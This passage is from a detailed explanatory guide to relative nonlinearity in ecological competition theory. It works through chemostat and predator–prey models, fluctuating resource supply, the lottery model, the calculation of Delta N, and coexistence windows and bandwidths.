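The prey in these models can overshoot because they breed at their own pace. A nutrient cannot overshoot in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium and a steady outflow. Armstrong and McGehee show that the total amount of nutrient in the vessel, including what the cells have taken up, approaches the concentration in the inflow whatever the microbes do. The amount left over then depends only on how many cells of each species there are, so it settles to a constant level and the R* rule applies. If two microbes coexist on one nutrient in a steady chemostat,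 some other process must be responsible, or one of the model's assumptions must be wrong, for example that cells respond to the nutrient without delay.

Competition for several nonliving resources can create fluctuations even without living prey. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) constructed a system in which competition among three species for three resources sustains a permanent cycle. Any number of further species can then share a fourth resource by growing at different points in that cycle. This is more like dividing up the seasons than relative nonlinearity, but a search for self-generated fluctuations should still include other species in the community as well as the two under study.

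### Recognising self-generated cycles in data

Population cycles are common in nature. Abrams and Holt cite a 1998 analysis of 694 long-term records of animal populations in the Northern Hemisphere, about 30 per cent of which showed cycles. But population counts alone don't show what causes the cycles. Bank voles and field voles coexist in Fennoscandia and have conspicuous cycles, but Abrams and Holt say that neither the cause of those cycles nor their effect on coexistence is known.

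The most obvious clue, that consumer 1 peaks after its prey, is weak evidence that it creates the fluctuation. In the model, the delay occurs because consumer 1 keeps increasing until the prey fall back to 100. The same delay would appear if the seasons drove the prey, because consumer 1 responds only to how much prey there is. The length of the cycle is more useful evidence. Feeding, birth and death rates set the period of a self-generated cycle, so there is no reason for it to match the calendar. Fluctuations that repeat every twelve months are more likely to be seasonal.

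If the prey grow roughly logistically and the consumer's growth curve has the Monod shape, a researcher can test whether to expect cycles by estimating each consumer's R* and half-saturation constant, F, and the prey's carrying capacity, K. Cycles are expected if 2R* + F is less than K. A consumer that doesn't meet this condition may still appear to cycle if storms or cold spells keep disturbing it, because its numbers swing a few times after each shock before they settle.

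An experiment can separate the two cases by holding external conditions constant. If the fluctuations persist, the organisms are producing them. Growing each consumer alone with the resource then shows which consumer is responsible and whether the other dampens them. The model also predicts that if the carrying capacity fell from 300 to 240, the cycles would stop, consumer 1 would hold the prey at a steady 100, and consumer 2 would die out, even though neither consumer's R* had changed.

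*Dynamics of competing herbivores*, a University of Calgary thesis, used this kind of manipulation on freshwater plankton. It added the water flea Daphnia to communities of rotifers, which are smaller grazers, and compared them with communities without it. At ordinary nutrient levels, Daphnia changed the dynamics of both the rotifers and the algae, and rotifer diversity increased, broadly as the theory predicted. In nutrient-enriched systems, the results contradicted the predictions.

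Researchers can also miss a cycle by measuring over too large an area. *Coexistence of cycling and dispersing consumer species* (Wilson and Abrams 2005) extended the 1980 model to consumers that move between patches. Prey may peak in one patch while crashing in another, so the total across patches can stay nearly constant even though local cycles keep both consumers in the system. Wilson and Abrams therefore recommend measuring densities at several spatial scales.

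They also found that movement can either help or hinder coexistence. When the cycles in different patches are out of step, the opportunist is more likely to find good conditions somewhere, which makes coexistence easier. But animals moving between these patches also even out the local cycles, which makes coexistence harder. Reducing movement usually narrowed the conditions for coexistence in simulations that tracked individual animals, but a low rate of movement often widened them in equations for a set of linked populations. The effect on a real pair of competitors therefore depends on how they live and spread.

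## Step three: identify fluctuations imposed from outside

Seasons, storms and floods occur whichever competitor is common, unlike the cycles in step two, which start and stop with the predator that causes them. If these outside events made the resource fluctuate by the same amount whichever species was resident, they could change which species wins but could not make the two coexist, as the ladybird example showed.

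A resident can still alter how much an outside fluctuation changes the resource. Spring rain may wash the same load of nutrients into a lake every year, but an alga that multiplies quickly in response will use up the added nutrients sooner than a slower one. Variation harms the gleaner more, so coexistence requires the resource to vary more when the gleaner is common than when the opportunist is. Johnson and Hastings argue that whether this happens depends on whether the environment changes the rate at which new resource arrives or changes birth and death rates.

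### When the supply varies

In 1973, Frank Stewart and Bruce Levin modelled competition for a resource supplied seasonally. Sze-Bi Hsu (1980) and Hal Smith (1981) studied chemostats in which the incoming nutrient rises and falls, and found that competitors can coexist under these conditions.

Johnson and Hastings explain this by the slope of each species' growth curve at its R*. When the supply rises, the resident population grows and consumes the surplus, and this correction is stronger when the curve is steep. A gleaner's curve has usually begun to level off by R*, so a gleaner removes less of the variation.

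Take a chemostat that loses a tenth of its contents per unit of time, so that both microbes have a death rate of 0.1. The nutrient concentration in the inflow averages 300. The gleaner is species 1 from step one, and the opportunist has a slightly higher R*, at 102 against 100:

gleaner: 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.1

opportunist: 0.5R/(R + 408) − 0.1

At R*, the slope is 0.00033 for the gleaner and 0.00078 for the opportunist. If the inflow rises and falls smoothly, and the swings are not too large, then:

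resource swing ≈ inflow swing × D/√(ω² + D²) × ω/√(ω² + a²)

Here D is the washout rate, 0.1, and ω is 2π divided by the period of the fluctuation. The first fraction is the smoothing due to the vessel's volume, which is the same for both residents. The second is the smoothing due to the resident. The strength of the resident's smoothing, a, is the slope at R* multiplied by the size of the resident population (measured as the nutrient its cells contain). The value of a is 0.067 for the gleaner and 0.155 for the opportunist.

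Under the approximation in step one, the opportunist has the advantage when the resource swings more than about 29 above and below its mean. Both species can therefore invade if the swing exceeds that threshold when the gleaner is resident but stays below it when the opportunist is resident.

| Period of the inflow | Resource swing per 100 of inflow swing, gleaner resident | Same, opportunist resident | Inflow swings that allow coexistence |
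|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 187 to 191 |
| 100 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 50 to 92 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.0 | None |

At a period of 10, neither population has time to change much within a cycle, so it hardly matters which one is resident. The gleaner wins if the inflow swings by less than 187, the opportunist wins if it swings by more than 191, and the two coexist only between those values. At a period of 1,000, either population can grow and shrink along with the supply. The resource then stays so close to the resident's R* that the gleaner always wins. The opportunist would need inflow swings of more than 300, which would take the concentration below zero. At a period of 100, the opportunist follows the supply fairly closely while the gleaner lags behind, and both persist over a wide range of inflow swings.

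Johnson and Hastings write that the gleaner's slope is necessarily shallower than the opportunist's, but some pairs break this rule. Consider a gleaner with the curve 0.2R/(R + 1) − 0.1 and an opportunist with 0.5R/(R + 10) − 0.1. Their R* values are 1 and 2.5, and the opportunist grows faster whenever the resource is above 5, so they show the usual trade-off. But the gleaner's slope at its R* is steeper, at 0.05 compared with 0.032 for the opportunist. If the inflow averages 10, the gleaner also has the larger population, so it smooths the supply better. Modest swings in supply would then work against coexistence. Anyone applying the test should measure both slopes, because knowing which species is the gleaner is not enough to tell which one steadies the resource.

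### How long the swings last

Abrupt changes in supply give much the same pattern. Burkart, Willeke and Frey (2022), in *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models*, simulated a gleaner and an opportunist with equal death rates while the supply switched between plenty and scarcity. When some resource remained in the scarce phase, the outcome depended on how the period compared with the time the populations needed to grow:

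- With fast switching, the opportunist replaced the gleaner over a range of schedules, but the two did not stably coexist.
- With slow switching, the gleaner won, because it had time to profit from its advantage when resources were short.
- With a period close to the populations' own growth times, both persisted over a band of conditions.

The three cases match the ones that Hutchinson distinguished for plankton, bacteria and birds.

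Burkart and colleagues found that if no resource is supplied during the scarce phase, coexistence is confined to a narrow range of conditions, however long the period. Both populations then shrink at the same rate during scarcity, so the gleaner gains no advantage from it. In their example with a period of 7 time units, the gleaner won when resources were available 75 per cent of the time and the opportunist won at 61 per cent. The two could coexist only near 64 per cent. When the spells of plenty are too short, both species die out.

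This coexistence is relative nonlinearity by the definitions in Chesson's framework, although Burkart and colleagues relate it to the storage effect. Growth in their model depends only on how much resource the populations have left unused, and the two species differ only in how their growth responds to that amount. The storage effect would require some other response to the environment. Burkart and colleagues warn against treating plenty and scarcity as separate niches for the two species, since under slow switching the gleaner can have the advantage in both.

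Abrams (2004), in *When does periodic variation in resource growth allow robust coexistence*, asked how much periodic variation in the growth of a single shared resource helps two consumers coexist. According to the formula, the difference between the two residents in the chemostat above matters most when the period is long enough for the opportunist's population to follow the supply but too short for the gleaner's to do so. If the two populations respond at nearly the same speed, at most a narrow range of conditions allows coexistence, whatever the period.

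A fluctuating supply can therefore easily change which species wins. A coccolithophore (a microscopic alga with chalky plates) outcompetes a diatom when nitrate flows steadily into a chemostat, but when nitrate arrives in pulses, the diatom outcompetes the coccolithophore at a rate that depends on how frequent the pulses are. This reversal shows that the diatom makes better use of pulses, but not that either species, when common, changes the fluctuations in the other's favour.

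Coexistence in the laboratory seems to need longer intervals between disturbances. Regularly disturbed phytoplankton cultures kept more species than steady ones only when the interval exceeded one generation. According to Johnson and Hastings, James Grover's phytoplankton microcosms of the early 1990s indicate that a fluctuating supply changes population dynamics and sometimes causes coexistence.

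Algae that store nutrients make such experiments harder to interpret. A later model by Grover includes species that fill their reserves during a pulse and live on them afterwards. Short, large pulses favour these species, which can either exclude or coexist with rivals that grow or take up nutrients faster. The model predicts the most potential for diversity when pulses are many generations apart, although very rare pulses leave the competitors almost equal. Coexistence in an experiment with such algae could therefore reflect differences in storage as well as in the curvature of growth.

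### When birth and death rates vary

Bad weather may also kill part of a resource population, or slow its breeding, without changing any external supply. The effect of such shocks is proportional to the population's size. A storm that kills a tenth of the prey removes 10 from a population of 100 and 11 from a population of 110. Johnson and Hastings infer that the resource should vary more when its average level is higher. They cite Taylor's law, the widespread pattern that populations with higher means also have higher variances.

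This would reverse the effect of the two residents. The gleaner keeps the resource at a lower level, so it would also reduce the variation, and variation is what the opportunist needs. Strong enough noise could still let the opportunist exclude the gleaner, but the two could not coexist. Johnson and Hastings summarize their conclusions for gleaners and opportunists in a table, here slightly rearranged, where "yes" means that coexistence is possible but not certain:

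| Source of the variation | Variation over time | Variation from place to place |
|---|---|---|
| Population cycles that the competitors create | Yes | Not applicable |
| Random changes in birth and death rates | No | No |
| Changes in the rate of resource supply | Yes | Yes |

The same argument applies to variation in space (right-hand column). If some patches receive more resource than others, a gleaner evens out the differences less than an opportunist does. Johnson and Hastings expect this to help coexistence most when consumers disperse widely, because consumers that stay where they were born build up in the rich patches and eat the surplus there.

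The "no" for random changes is less secure than the "yes" for supply. It rests on the average level of the resource and leaves out how strongly each resident steadies it. The two can pull in opposite directions, as the Armstrong–McGehee predators from step two show. Suppose that the environment can support only 240 prey, so that neither predator causes lasting cycles, and add small random shocks to the prey's per-capita growth rate. Near the balance point, the variance of prey numbers is approximately:

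variance ≈ (shock strength)² × (R*)² / 2d

Here d measures how strongly a surplus of prey slows the prey's own growth while predator numbers stay fixed. The opportunist's higher R*, 111 against 100, raises the variance in prey by 23 per cent when it is the resident. But d is 0.046 with the opportunist as resident and 0.0028 with the gleaner, because gleaners are already eating nearly as fast as they can and so eat few of the extra prey. This difference in d outweighs the difference in R*, and the variance is about 13 times as high when the gleaner is common.

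With the gleaner as resident, shocks strong enough to give a variance of about 1,700 would raise the average prey level to the 111 that the opportunist needs. With the opportunist as resident, the same shocks would give a variance of only about 120, and the gleaner could easily withstand that. Slightly stronger shocks should therefore let each species invade the other. These figures are rough because they come from a small-shock approximation, but the difference in variance between the two residents is large.

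The model with random shocks in step one is a second exception. Its shocks act on the species with the saturating response, so the resource varies more when that species is common. In any particular system, it is therefore safer to estimate the variation under each resident than to infer it from the type of noise.

Chesson wrote in 2000 that relative nonlinearity "is best viewed as modifying other mechanisms", because it has limited power to promote coexistence by itself. On this view, it usually helps by reducing the dominance of a superior competitor whose growth curve bends downwards more sharply, while something else stabilizes coexistence. Johnson and Hastings reply that this holds in general only where random variation in birth and death rates makes the resource fluctuate, and that varying supply and self-generated cycles can stabilize competition without another mechanism. The chemostat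 example supports their claim about supply. The effect is easy to miss there because the same two species coexist at one supply period and exclude each other at another.

### Differences in lifespan

Competitors can also differ in curvature because they have different lifespans. Ecologists study this with the lottery model, in which adults hold fixed sites, such as territories on a coral reef. Some adults die each year, and the offspring of all species compete at random for the vacant sites. A species that produces 70 per cent of the offspring wins about 70 per cent of the vacant sites.

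Suppose that a fraction d of a species' adults die each year, and let c be the number of offspring competing for each vacancy, relative to the level at which the species just replaces its losses. If its own reproduction stays constant, its numbers change each year by a factor of

1 − d + d/c

Compare a long-lived species that loses 10 per cent of its adults a year with a short-lived one that loses 50 per cent, and let competition alternate between half and double its usual level:

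| | Long-lived (d = 0.1) | Short-lived (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Year with half the competition | × 1.10 | × 1.50 |
| Year with double the competition | × 0.95 | × 0.75 |
| Both years together | × 1.045 | × 1.125 |
| Rise in typical competition that cancels the gain | 23% | 13% |

Both species gain from the variation, and the short-lived one gains more per year. But the short-lived species' numbers respond more strongly to any increase in competition, so a smaller increase cancels its gain. The long-lived species can therefore withstand a higher average level of competition when competition fluctuates, just as the opportunist ladybird tolerates fluctuations that raise the gleaner's requirement.

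For relative nonlinearity to stabilize the pair, competition must fluctuate more when the short-lived species is common. A resident produces nearly all the offspring, so competition for sites fluctuates about as much as the resident's reproduction does. The short-lived species' reproduction must therefore vary more with the weather.

Yuan and Chesson (2015), in *The relative importance of relative nonlinearity and the storage effect*, found that relative nonlinearity contributes substantially in the lottery model when adult death rates differ greatly and the species with the higher death rate is more sensitive to environmental variation. If the long-lived species is more sensitive, its presence increases the fluctuations that favour it, and the mechanism works against coexistence.

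The storage effect often operates in the same model, because different species may have their best years for reproduction at different times. It weakens when the species' good years coincide, since a rare species then has few good years without heavy competition. Yuan and Chesson found that relative nonlinearity can compensate for this weakening, and that in some circumstances it is stronger than the storage effect or is the only mechanism that lets the species coexist.

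In *Coexistence by recruitment variation*, a conference talk on the same comparison, Yuan and Chesson (2009) reported that the storage effect was much stronger than relative nonlinearity in most cases. More environmental variation strengthened both mechanisms, so a more variable climate would not by itself favour relative nonlinearity. They found that relative nonlinearity could be the sole stabilizing mechanism only in a narrow range of conditions, and concluded that earlier work had usually been justified in neglecting it. By 2015 they thought that neglecting it entirely was unjustified. The two conclusions are compatible because a mechanism can be weak for most pairs of species but decisive for a few.

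Different lifespans do not create relative nonlinearity in every model of competition for space. In a nest-site model that Barabás and colleagues describe, each species' growth rate increases linearly with the fraction of empty sites, so even very different death rates create no difference in curvature. Researchers who found only a difference in lifespan in the field would still need to show that growth responds nonlinearly to competition.

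### A predator that survives by switching

An environment that keeps changing can also save a species that would die out under each set of conditions alone. Noronha and Kaneko demonstrated this in *A loser in both environments can survive by switching between them* (July 2026), using a model that looks at first like a case of relative nonlinearity.

The two species in the model are a predator and its prey. The prey grow logistically, and the predator's per-capita growth rate is the number of prey, x, minus its own death rate. In arbitrary units, the environments are:

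| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prey's maximum growth rate | 1 | 4 |
| Prey's carrying capacity | 1 | 2 |
| Predator's death rate (and the prey level it needs) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The predator needs slightly more prey than either environment can support, so it dies out in both. Very slow switching doesn't help, because the prey spend half their time near 1 and half near 2, which averages 1.5, while the predator needs an average of 1.6.

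Fast switching raises the average number of prey. The prey grow four times as fast in environment 2, so they recover quickly there and decline more slowly after each return to environment 1. In the limit of very fast switching, they settle near 1.67, and a rare predator grows at a rate of about 0.07. Noronha and Kaneko calculate that the predator survives regular switching if each environment lasts less than about 1.4 time units, and random switching if each lasts less than about 0.65 on average. The limit is lower for random switching because an unusually long spell in the favourable environment helps the predator less and less as the prey approach their carrying capacity, while a long spell in the damaging one keeps reducing the predator's numbers.

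Relative nonlinearity is not the cause. The predator's growth curve is a straight line in each environment, so only the average number of prey matters to it. That average depends on the speed of switching because the prey grow logistically. The model also has only one consumer, so there is no second growth curve to compare with the predator's. The result explains how a predator can persist with its prey, not how two competitors can share a resource.

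Noronha and Kaneko also derived a criterion for any two-species system in which one species dies out in both environments. At each level of the other population, it adds the threatened species' growth while that population is rising to its growth while that population is falling. At 1.5 prey, for example, the predator's logarithmic growth per unit of prey is −0.40 while the prey are rising in environment 2 and +0.53 while they are falling in environment 1. The total is positive, so some schedule of switching can rescue the predator.

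The criterion could also apply to two competitors, but a positive total would not show that relative nonlinearity is responsible. In the switching example from step one, the growth curves themselves change with the environment, and this alone can keep the weaker competitor in the system. A researcher would still have to check the mechanism's two requirements before attributing the weaker competitor's survival to relative nonlinearity. Noronha and Kaneko know of no experiment that has demonstrated survival by switching in living populations.

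## Step four: calculate what the mechanism contributes

Delta N is the part of an invasion growth rate that is due to relative nonlinearity. The calculation runs in this order:

1. Fit a model. It needs a growth curve for each competitor and an equation for how the resource is supplied and used up.
2. Run the model with the resident alone until it settles into a constant level, a repeating cycle, or random variation with a steady average and variance.
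3. Introduce the invader at a density too low to affect the resource.
4. Average the invader's growth rate over a long run.
5. Separate the part of that average that is due to relative nonlinearity.

The researcher then swaps the two competitors and repeats the calculation. Ellner, Snyder and Adler (2016) describe a similar procedure for the storage effect in *How to quantify the temporal storage effect using simulations instead of math*. They keep the invader at zero, or below about one part in 100 million, and discard the early part of the run. They also check that the resident's average growth rate is zero, as it should be if the code is right.

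Letting the resident settle first can change whether the invader can invade. In the Armstrong–McGehee model from step two, consumer 2 can invade only after consumer 1 and its prey have settled into their cycle.

### The formula for Delta N

The formula applies the variance approximation from step one to both competitors. For each species, φ is the slope of its growth curve at its own R*, and ψ is the second derivative there. The subscript i marks the invader and s the resident, and V is the variance of the resource while s is resident. Then:

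invader: rᵢ ≈ φᵢ(mean R − Rᵢ*) + ½ψᵢV

resident: 0 ≈ φₛ(mean R − Rₛ*) + ½ψₛV

The resident's average is zero, as step one showed. Multiplying the resident's line by φᵢ/φₛ and subtracting it from the invader's removes the mean resource level, which is often hard to predict:

rᵢ ≈ φᵢ(Rₛ* − Rᵢ*) + ½[ψᵢ − (φᵢ/φₛ)ψₛ]V

The first term is the competitive gap, expressed as a growth rate. The second is Delta N. The ratio φᵢ/φₛ, called a scaling factor, measures how strongly the invader responds to a small change in the resource relative to the resident.

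Chesson's formula covers any number of species, S, competing for one resource:

ΔNᵢ = ½[ψᵢVᵢ − (1/(S − 1)) × Σ(φᵢ/φₛ)ψₛVₛ]

The sum runs over all the residents. Vᵢ and Vₛ are the average squared distances of the resource from Rᵢ* and Rₛ*, measured while species i is the invader. When fluctuations are small and the R* values are close together, both nearly equal the ordinary variance. Barabás and colleagues include the ½ in their starting approximation but omit it from their final formula, so using that formula doubles the calculated effect.

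We can apply the formula to the gleaner and opportunist in step three's chemostat. Suppose the inflow oscillates with a period of 100 and an amplitude of 70. The resource then has a variance of 827 when the gleaner is resident and 248 when the opportunist is. The second derivatives are −0.0000044 for the gleaner and −0.0000031 for the opportunist.

| | Gleaner invading | Opportunist invading |
|---|---|---|
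| Variance of the resource | 248 | 827 |
| Competitive gap | +0.00067 | −0.00157 |
| Delta N | −0.00039 | +0.00305 |
| Invasion growth rate | +0.00028 | +0.00148 |

Fluctuations reduce the gleaner's advantage by a little over half and give the opportunist nearly twice what it needs to overcome its disadvantage, so both can invade.

The two species' R* values differ by 2 units of resource, but this gap gives two different growth rates because the opportunist responds more steeply to the resource. Dividing each column by the invader's slope converts its values to units of resource. The gap is then +2 for the gleaner and −2 for the opportunist, and Delta N is −1.17 and +3.89, respectively.

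### The coexistence window

Once the gap is the same size for both competitors, it is easy to see how large it can be. Let k be the stronger competitor's advantage under constant conditions. Let N₁ be Delta N for the stronger competitor and N₂ be Delta N for the weaker one. If no other mechanism is at work, the invasion growth rates are:

stronger competitor: k + N₁

weaker competitor: −k + N₂

Both are positive only if

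−N₁ < k < N₂

In the chemostat, k has to lie between 1.17 and 3.89 units of resource, and it is 2. The following cases use made-up growth rates:

| k | N₁ | N₂ | Stronger competitor's rate | Weaker competitor's rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.015 | 0.025 | +0.005 | +0.005 | Both persist |
| 0.02 | −0.025 | 0.025 | −0.005 | +0.005 | The former winner dies out |
| 0.2 | −0.015 | 0.025 | +0.185 | −0.175 | The stronger competitor wins |
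| 0.2 | −0.025 | 0.025 | +0.175 | −0.175 | The stronger competitor wins |

In the first case, coexistence is possible for any k between 0.015 and 0.025. A gap smaller than this also prevents coexistence. If k were 0.01, the stronger competitor's invasion growth rate would be −0.005, and fluctuations would eliminate it. In the second case, no value of k allows coexistence, because both limits are 0.025. When k is 0.2, the same fluctuations are far too weak to change the outcome.

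### The stabilizing and equalizing parts

The stabilizing part of Delta N is its average over the two competitors, with each in turn as the invader. The equalizing part is each competitor's deviation from that average. In the first case above, the average of −0.015 and 0.025 is 0.005, and the deviations are −0.020 and +0.020. The deviations exactly cancel the competitive gap of 0.02, so each competitor's growth rate when rare equals the average, 0.005.

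In the second case the average is zero. The deviations of −0.025 and +0.025 turn a lead of 0.02 into a deficit of 0.005, so the fluctuations only change which species wins. These deviations can overshoot and create a gap in the other direction, even though ecologists call them equalizing.

For two species on one resource, the formula for Delta N gives the stabilizing part directly, in units of resource:

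stabilizing part ≈ ¼(ψ₂/φ₂ − ψ₁/φ₁)(V₁ − V₂)

V₁ is the variance when species 1 is resident, and V₂ is the variance when species 2 is. The first bracket is the difference in curvature, relative to slope, and the second is the difference between the two variances. The mechanism requires both differences, so there is no stabilization if either bracket is zero. For the chemostat, the result is ¼ × 0.0094 × 579 = 1.36.

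The same algebra shows that Delta N always has opposite signs for the two species, as long as the approximation holds. The species that fluctuations favor has a positive Delta N even when the fluctuations are the same whichever species is resident, so a positive value for one species is not evidence of stabilization. Testing for stabilization requires Delta N for both species, not just the weaker competitor.

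A positive average does not guarantee coexistence either. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two species whose scaled invasion growth rates are 3 and −1. The average is 1, but the second species cannot invade.

According to Barabás and colleagues, Chesson treated stabilization as a separate property of each species in 2000, then redefined it as an average over the community in 2003. Most studies still cite the earlier paper, and many use another definition, based on how much two species' niches overlap in a Lotka–Volterra model. Song, Barabás and Saavedra prove in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (2019) that this definition can never coincide with the community average, although both correctly predict when two Lotka–Volterra competitors coexist. A "stabilizing niche difference" calculated from a Lotka–Volterra model includes no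 relative nonlinearity, for the reason given in step one.

### Switching fluctuations off in a simulation

Chesson's method requires new algebra for each new model. Ellner and colleagues mention a study of desert annuals that needed 17 pages of it. They instead calculate average growth rates numerically, with and without the feature of interest. *An Expanded Modern Coexistence Theory for Empirical Applications* (Ellner, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach from the storage effect to other mechanisms.

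Researchers first run the full model, with everything fluctuating, and record the conditions at each moment. They then use that record to recalculate the growth rates with every selected variable held at its average, then with one variable fluctuating at a time, and finally with all of them fluctuating together. The residents keep their abundances from the full run in every calculation. If the residents could adjust to the less variable conditions, competition would change too, and the result would mix the direct effect of the fluctuation with its indirect effects.

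Consider an annual plant invading a field of 100 resident plants. Half its seeds germinate each year, and another 40 per cent survive in the soil. Each seed therefore leaves this many seeds the following year:

0.4 + 0.5λ/(1 + 100α)

Here λ is the number of seeds a plant produces without neighbours, and α is the competition coefficient, which measures how strongly each neighbour reduces seed production. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the whole expression. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, with λ = 40 and α = 0.3 in wet years, and λ = 20 and α = 0.1 in dry years.

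| Term | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | Hold λ at 30 and α at 0.2 | +0.108 |
| Varying competition coefficients | Let only α vary, then subtract the constant term | +0.114 |
| Varying seed production | Let only λ vary, then subtract the constant term | −0.023 |
| Interaction | Let both vary, then subtract the three terms above | −0.042 |
| Invasion growth rate | Add the four terms | +0.157 |

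Nearly all of the interaction, −0.040, arises because competition is strongest in the years when seed production is highest. The storage effect depends on this covariance.

Ellner and colleagues calculate the same terms for the resident and subtract them from the invader's. The resident's terms add up to zero, so the subtraction leaves the invasion growth rate unchanged. They subtract them because a fluctuation that helps the invader may help the resident even more.

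### Two meanings of "relative nonlinearity"

Some studies call the second and third terms in the table relative nonlinearity. For example, *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition* (Lin and Chu, 2026) describes a greenhouse experiment on eight annual plants and attributes coexistence mainly to "relative nonlinearity in interaction strength". These terms measure how growth responds when a model coefficient changes with the weather, whereas relative nonlinearity of competition concerns the response to one fluctuating resource. The shared name is understandable because both come from averaging a curved function.

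The two meanings can differ greatly. In this example, the number of neighbours never changes and the model contains no resource, yet variation in α adds 0.114 to the invader's growth rate. This happens because each further increase in α reduces that rate by less than the one before.

If such a term, minus the resident's value, has a positive average across all the species as invaders, a reader may infer that variation in that coefficient helps rare species on average in the fitted model. If removing the term would make a species' invasion growth rate negative, the species depends on it. Neither result shows that the species' growth curves for water, light or any other resource differ in curvature, or that either species changes how that resource fluctuates when it is common, because a competition coefficient combines the effects of everything that neighbours take. To test for relative nonlinearity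 in competition for water, for instance, researchers would have to measure growth at several levels of soil moisture and record how moisture fluctuates under each resident.

Readers have to check which variable fluctuates in each study. Hallett, Shoemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Rainfall variability maintains grass-forb species coexistence*, use "relative nonlinearity" for a mechanism in grassland plants under variable rainfall. Letten (2018) uses it for competition among nectar yeasts.

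Specialists have also confused relative nonlinearity of competition with the effect of species' curved responses to the environment. In 2016, Ellner and colleagues found that the storage effect was too weak to explain how two diatoms coexisted under fluctuating temperatures, and inferred that relative nonlinearity of competition must be essential. In 2018 they wrote, "We were wrong." They had overlooked the species' curved responses to temperature itself, which Chesson's method includes in the baseline growth rate. In their later analysis, they report "relative nonlinearity in temperature" and "relative nonlinearity in silicate" separately. Of the two, only silicate was a shared resource, and its term was slightly negative for both species.

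### How scaling factors change the answer

Researchers can divide an invasion growth rate into parts in more than one way. For the two species from step one, when the gleaner is resident and the resource alternates between 50 and 250, the opportunist's invasion growth rate is +0.0385. With the scaling factor, this is the sum of a competitive gap of −0.011 and a Delta N of +0.0495.

Ellner and colleagues instead subtract the resident's terms without scaling them. The competitive gap is still −0.011, but the remainder now has two parts. The rise in the average resource level from 100 to 150 contributes +0.037, and the direct response to fluctuation contributes +0.0125. Only the direct response would be called relative nonlinearity, and it is a quarter of the value calculated with scaling.

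Both divisions are valid, but they answer different questions. The upper limit of the coexistence window depends on the total effect of fluctuation on the weaker competitor, including the effect of the rise in the average. Someone who used 0.0125 as the limit would wrongly conclude that the opportunist could not overcome a gap of 0.03.

For two species on one resource, the scaling factor is the ratio of two slopes. In larger communities, the factors may not be unique when residents outnumber the resources, and factors that cancel the average levels of all the resources may not exist when there are at least as many resources as species. Scaling factors can also exaggerate minor effects. In a model of three beach grasses, Ellner and colleagues found that one scaling factor was 4.7, which made a benefit that one resident gave the other look like a large disadvantage for the invader. The effect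 was small when they compared the invader with each resident separately.

*Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* compares scaling factors with three alternatives:

- The simple comparison gives every resident equal weight.
- Speed conversion factors adjust for differences in generation time, so that fast-living species do not dominate the result.
- The invader–invader comparison sets a species when rare against the same species when common.

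Johnson and Hastings advise against using scaling factors to measure mechanisms in real communities, and recommend speed conversion when generation times differ. None of these choices affects the invasion growth rate, but a conclusion about relative nonlinearity may depend on the weights. The researcher can check this by recalculating the contribution with different weights.

### Large swings and short records

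Like the variance approximation, Chesson's formula is less accurate when fluctuations are large. When the resource alternates between 50 and 250, the variance is 10,000, and the two-species formula gives the opportunist a Delta N of 0.066 instead of 0.0495. The formula uses the bend in the gleaner's growth curve at its R* of 100, but the average resource level has risen to 150, where the curve bends less than half as sharply. Barabás and colleagues warn that removing a species can move the resource far from the level where the approximation is accurate.

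The error is visible here because the parts add up to +0.055, while the simulated invasion growth rate is +0.0385. *Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) distinguishes "small-noise" terms, which only approximate the invasion growth rate, from "exact" terms, which always add up to it, and notes that many published formulas mix the two. Small-noise terms are quicker to calculate, which helps when researchers repeat the calculation for thousands of plausible parameter values to see how uncertain Delta N is.

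The resident's average growth rate should be zero, so a nonzero average is a sign that the record is too short. A resident that happens to double over ten years averages +0.069 a year, nearly three times the larger Delta N in the made-up cases above. Even over 100 years, one doubling would leave an average of 0.007, enough to hide an invasion growth rate of 0.005.

For simulations, Ellner and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the length of the run or the frequency of observations would not meaningfully change the result. They simulated the diatoms for 3,600 days and used ten readings a day from the last 1,200 days, which covered 20 complete temperature cycles.

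Very long runs can also mislead. Johnson and Hastings point out that a maple's invasion growth rate might take 500,000 years to converge, by which time the model would no longer describe the tree's environment. A real population could also die out during a long bad spell that a simulated one survives. In a field study, the range of weather in the original data usually limits the result more than the length of the simulation does. A researcher can run a fitted model for far longer than the record, but if no severe drought occurred during those years, the simulation will not show how either species responds to one.

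## Step five: compare the effect with the competitive gap

The coexistence window from step four shows whether the effect is large enough to offset the competitive gap between a particular pair of competitors. Theory can also show the largest disadvantage the mechanism could ever offset.

Ecologists long assumed that relative nonlinearity could offset very little of a competitive gap. Abrams and Holt describe a consensus that population cycles promote coexistence only weakly, and trace it through Hsu's work of 1980 and Chesson's of 1994. They tested this view by calculating coexistence bandwidths for the Armstrong–McGehee model from step two. A coexistence bandwidth is the range of R* values that one competitor can have and still coexist with a given rival. R* is a sensible measure because climate and mortality keep changing it, so ordinary variation would soon push two species out of a narrow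 bandwidth.

### How wide the bandwidth is

Abrams and Holt measured the resource as a fraction of its carrying capacity, so that R runs from 0 to 1, and rescaled time to match. The two growth curves become:

consumer 1: a₁R/(1 + bR) − d₁

consumer 2: a₂R − d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are death rates, and a₁ and a₂ measure how fast each consumer turns scarce prey into offspring. The parameter b is the resource's carrying capacity divided by consumer 1's half-saturation constant, so a higher b means consumer 1 saturates earlier. Consumer 1 reaches half its maximum feeding rate at 10 per cent of the carrying capacity if b is 10, and at 80 per cent if b is 1.25. Armstrong and McGehee's 1980 values give a b of 300/50 = 6. The same consumer would have a b of 3 if the carrying capacity were half as large.

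Consumer 2's bandwidth runs from R₁* to the average resource level during consumer 1's cycle, the two limits from step two. Because consumer 2 keeps the resource steady, consumer 1's Delta N is zero, and the two consumers coexist whenever the gap between their R* values is between zero and the bandwidth.

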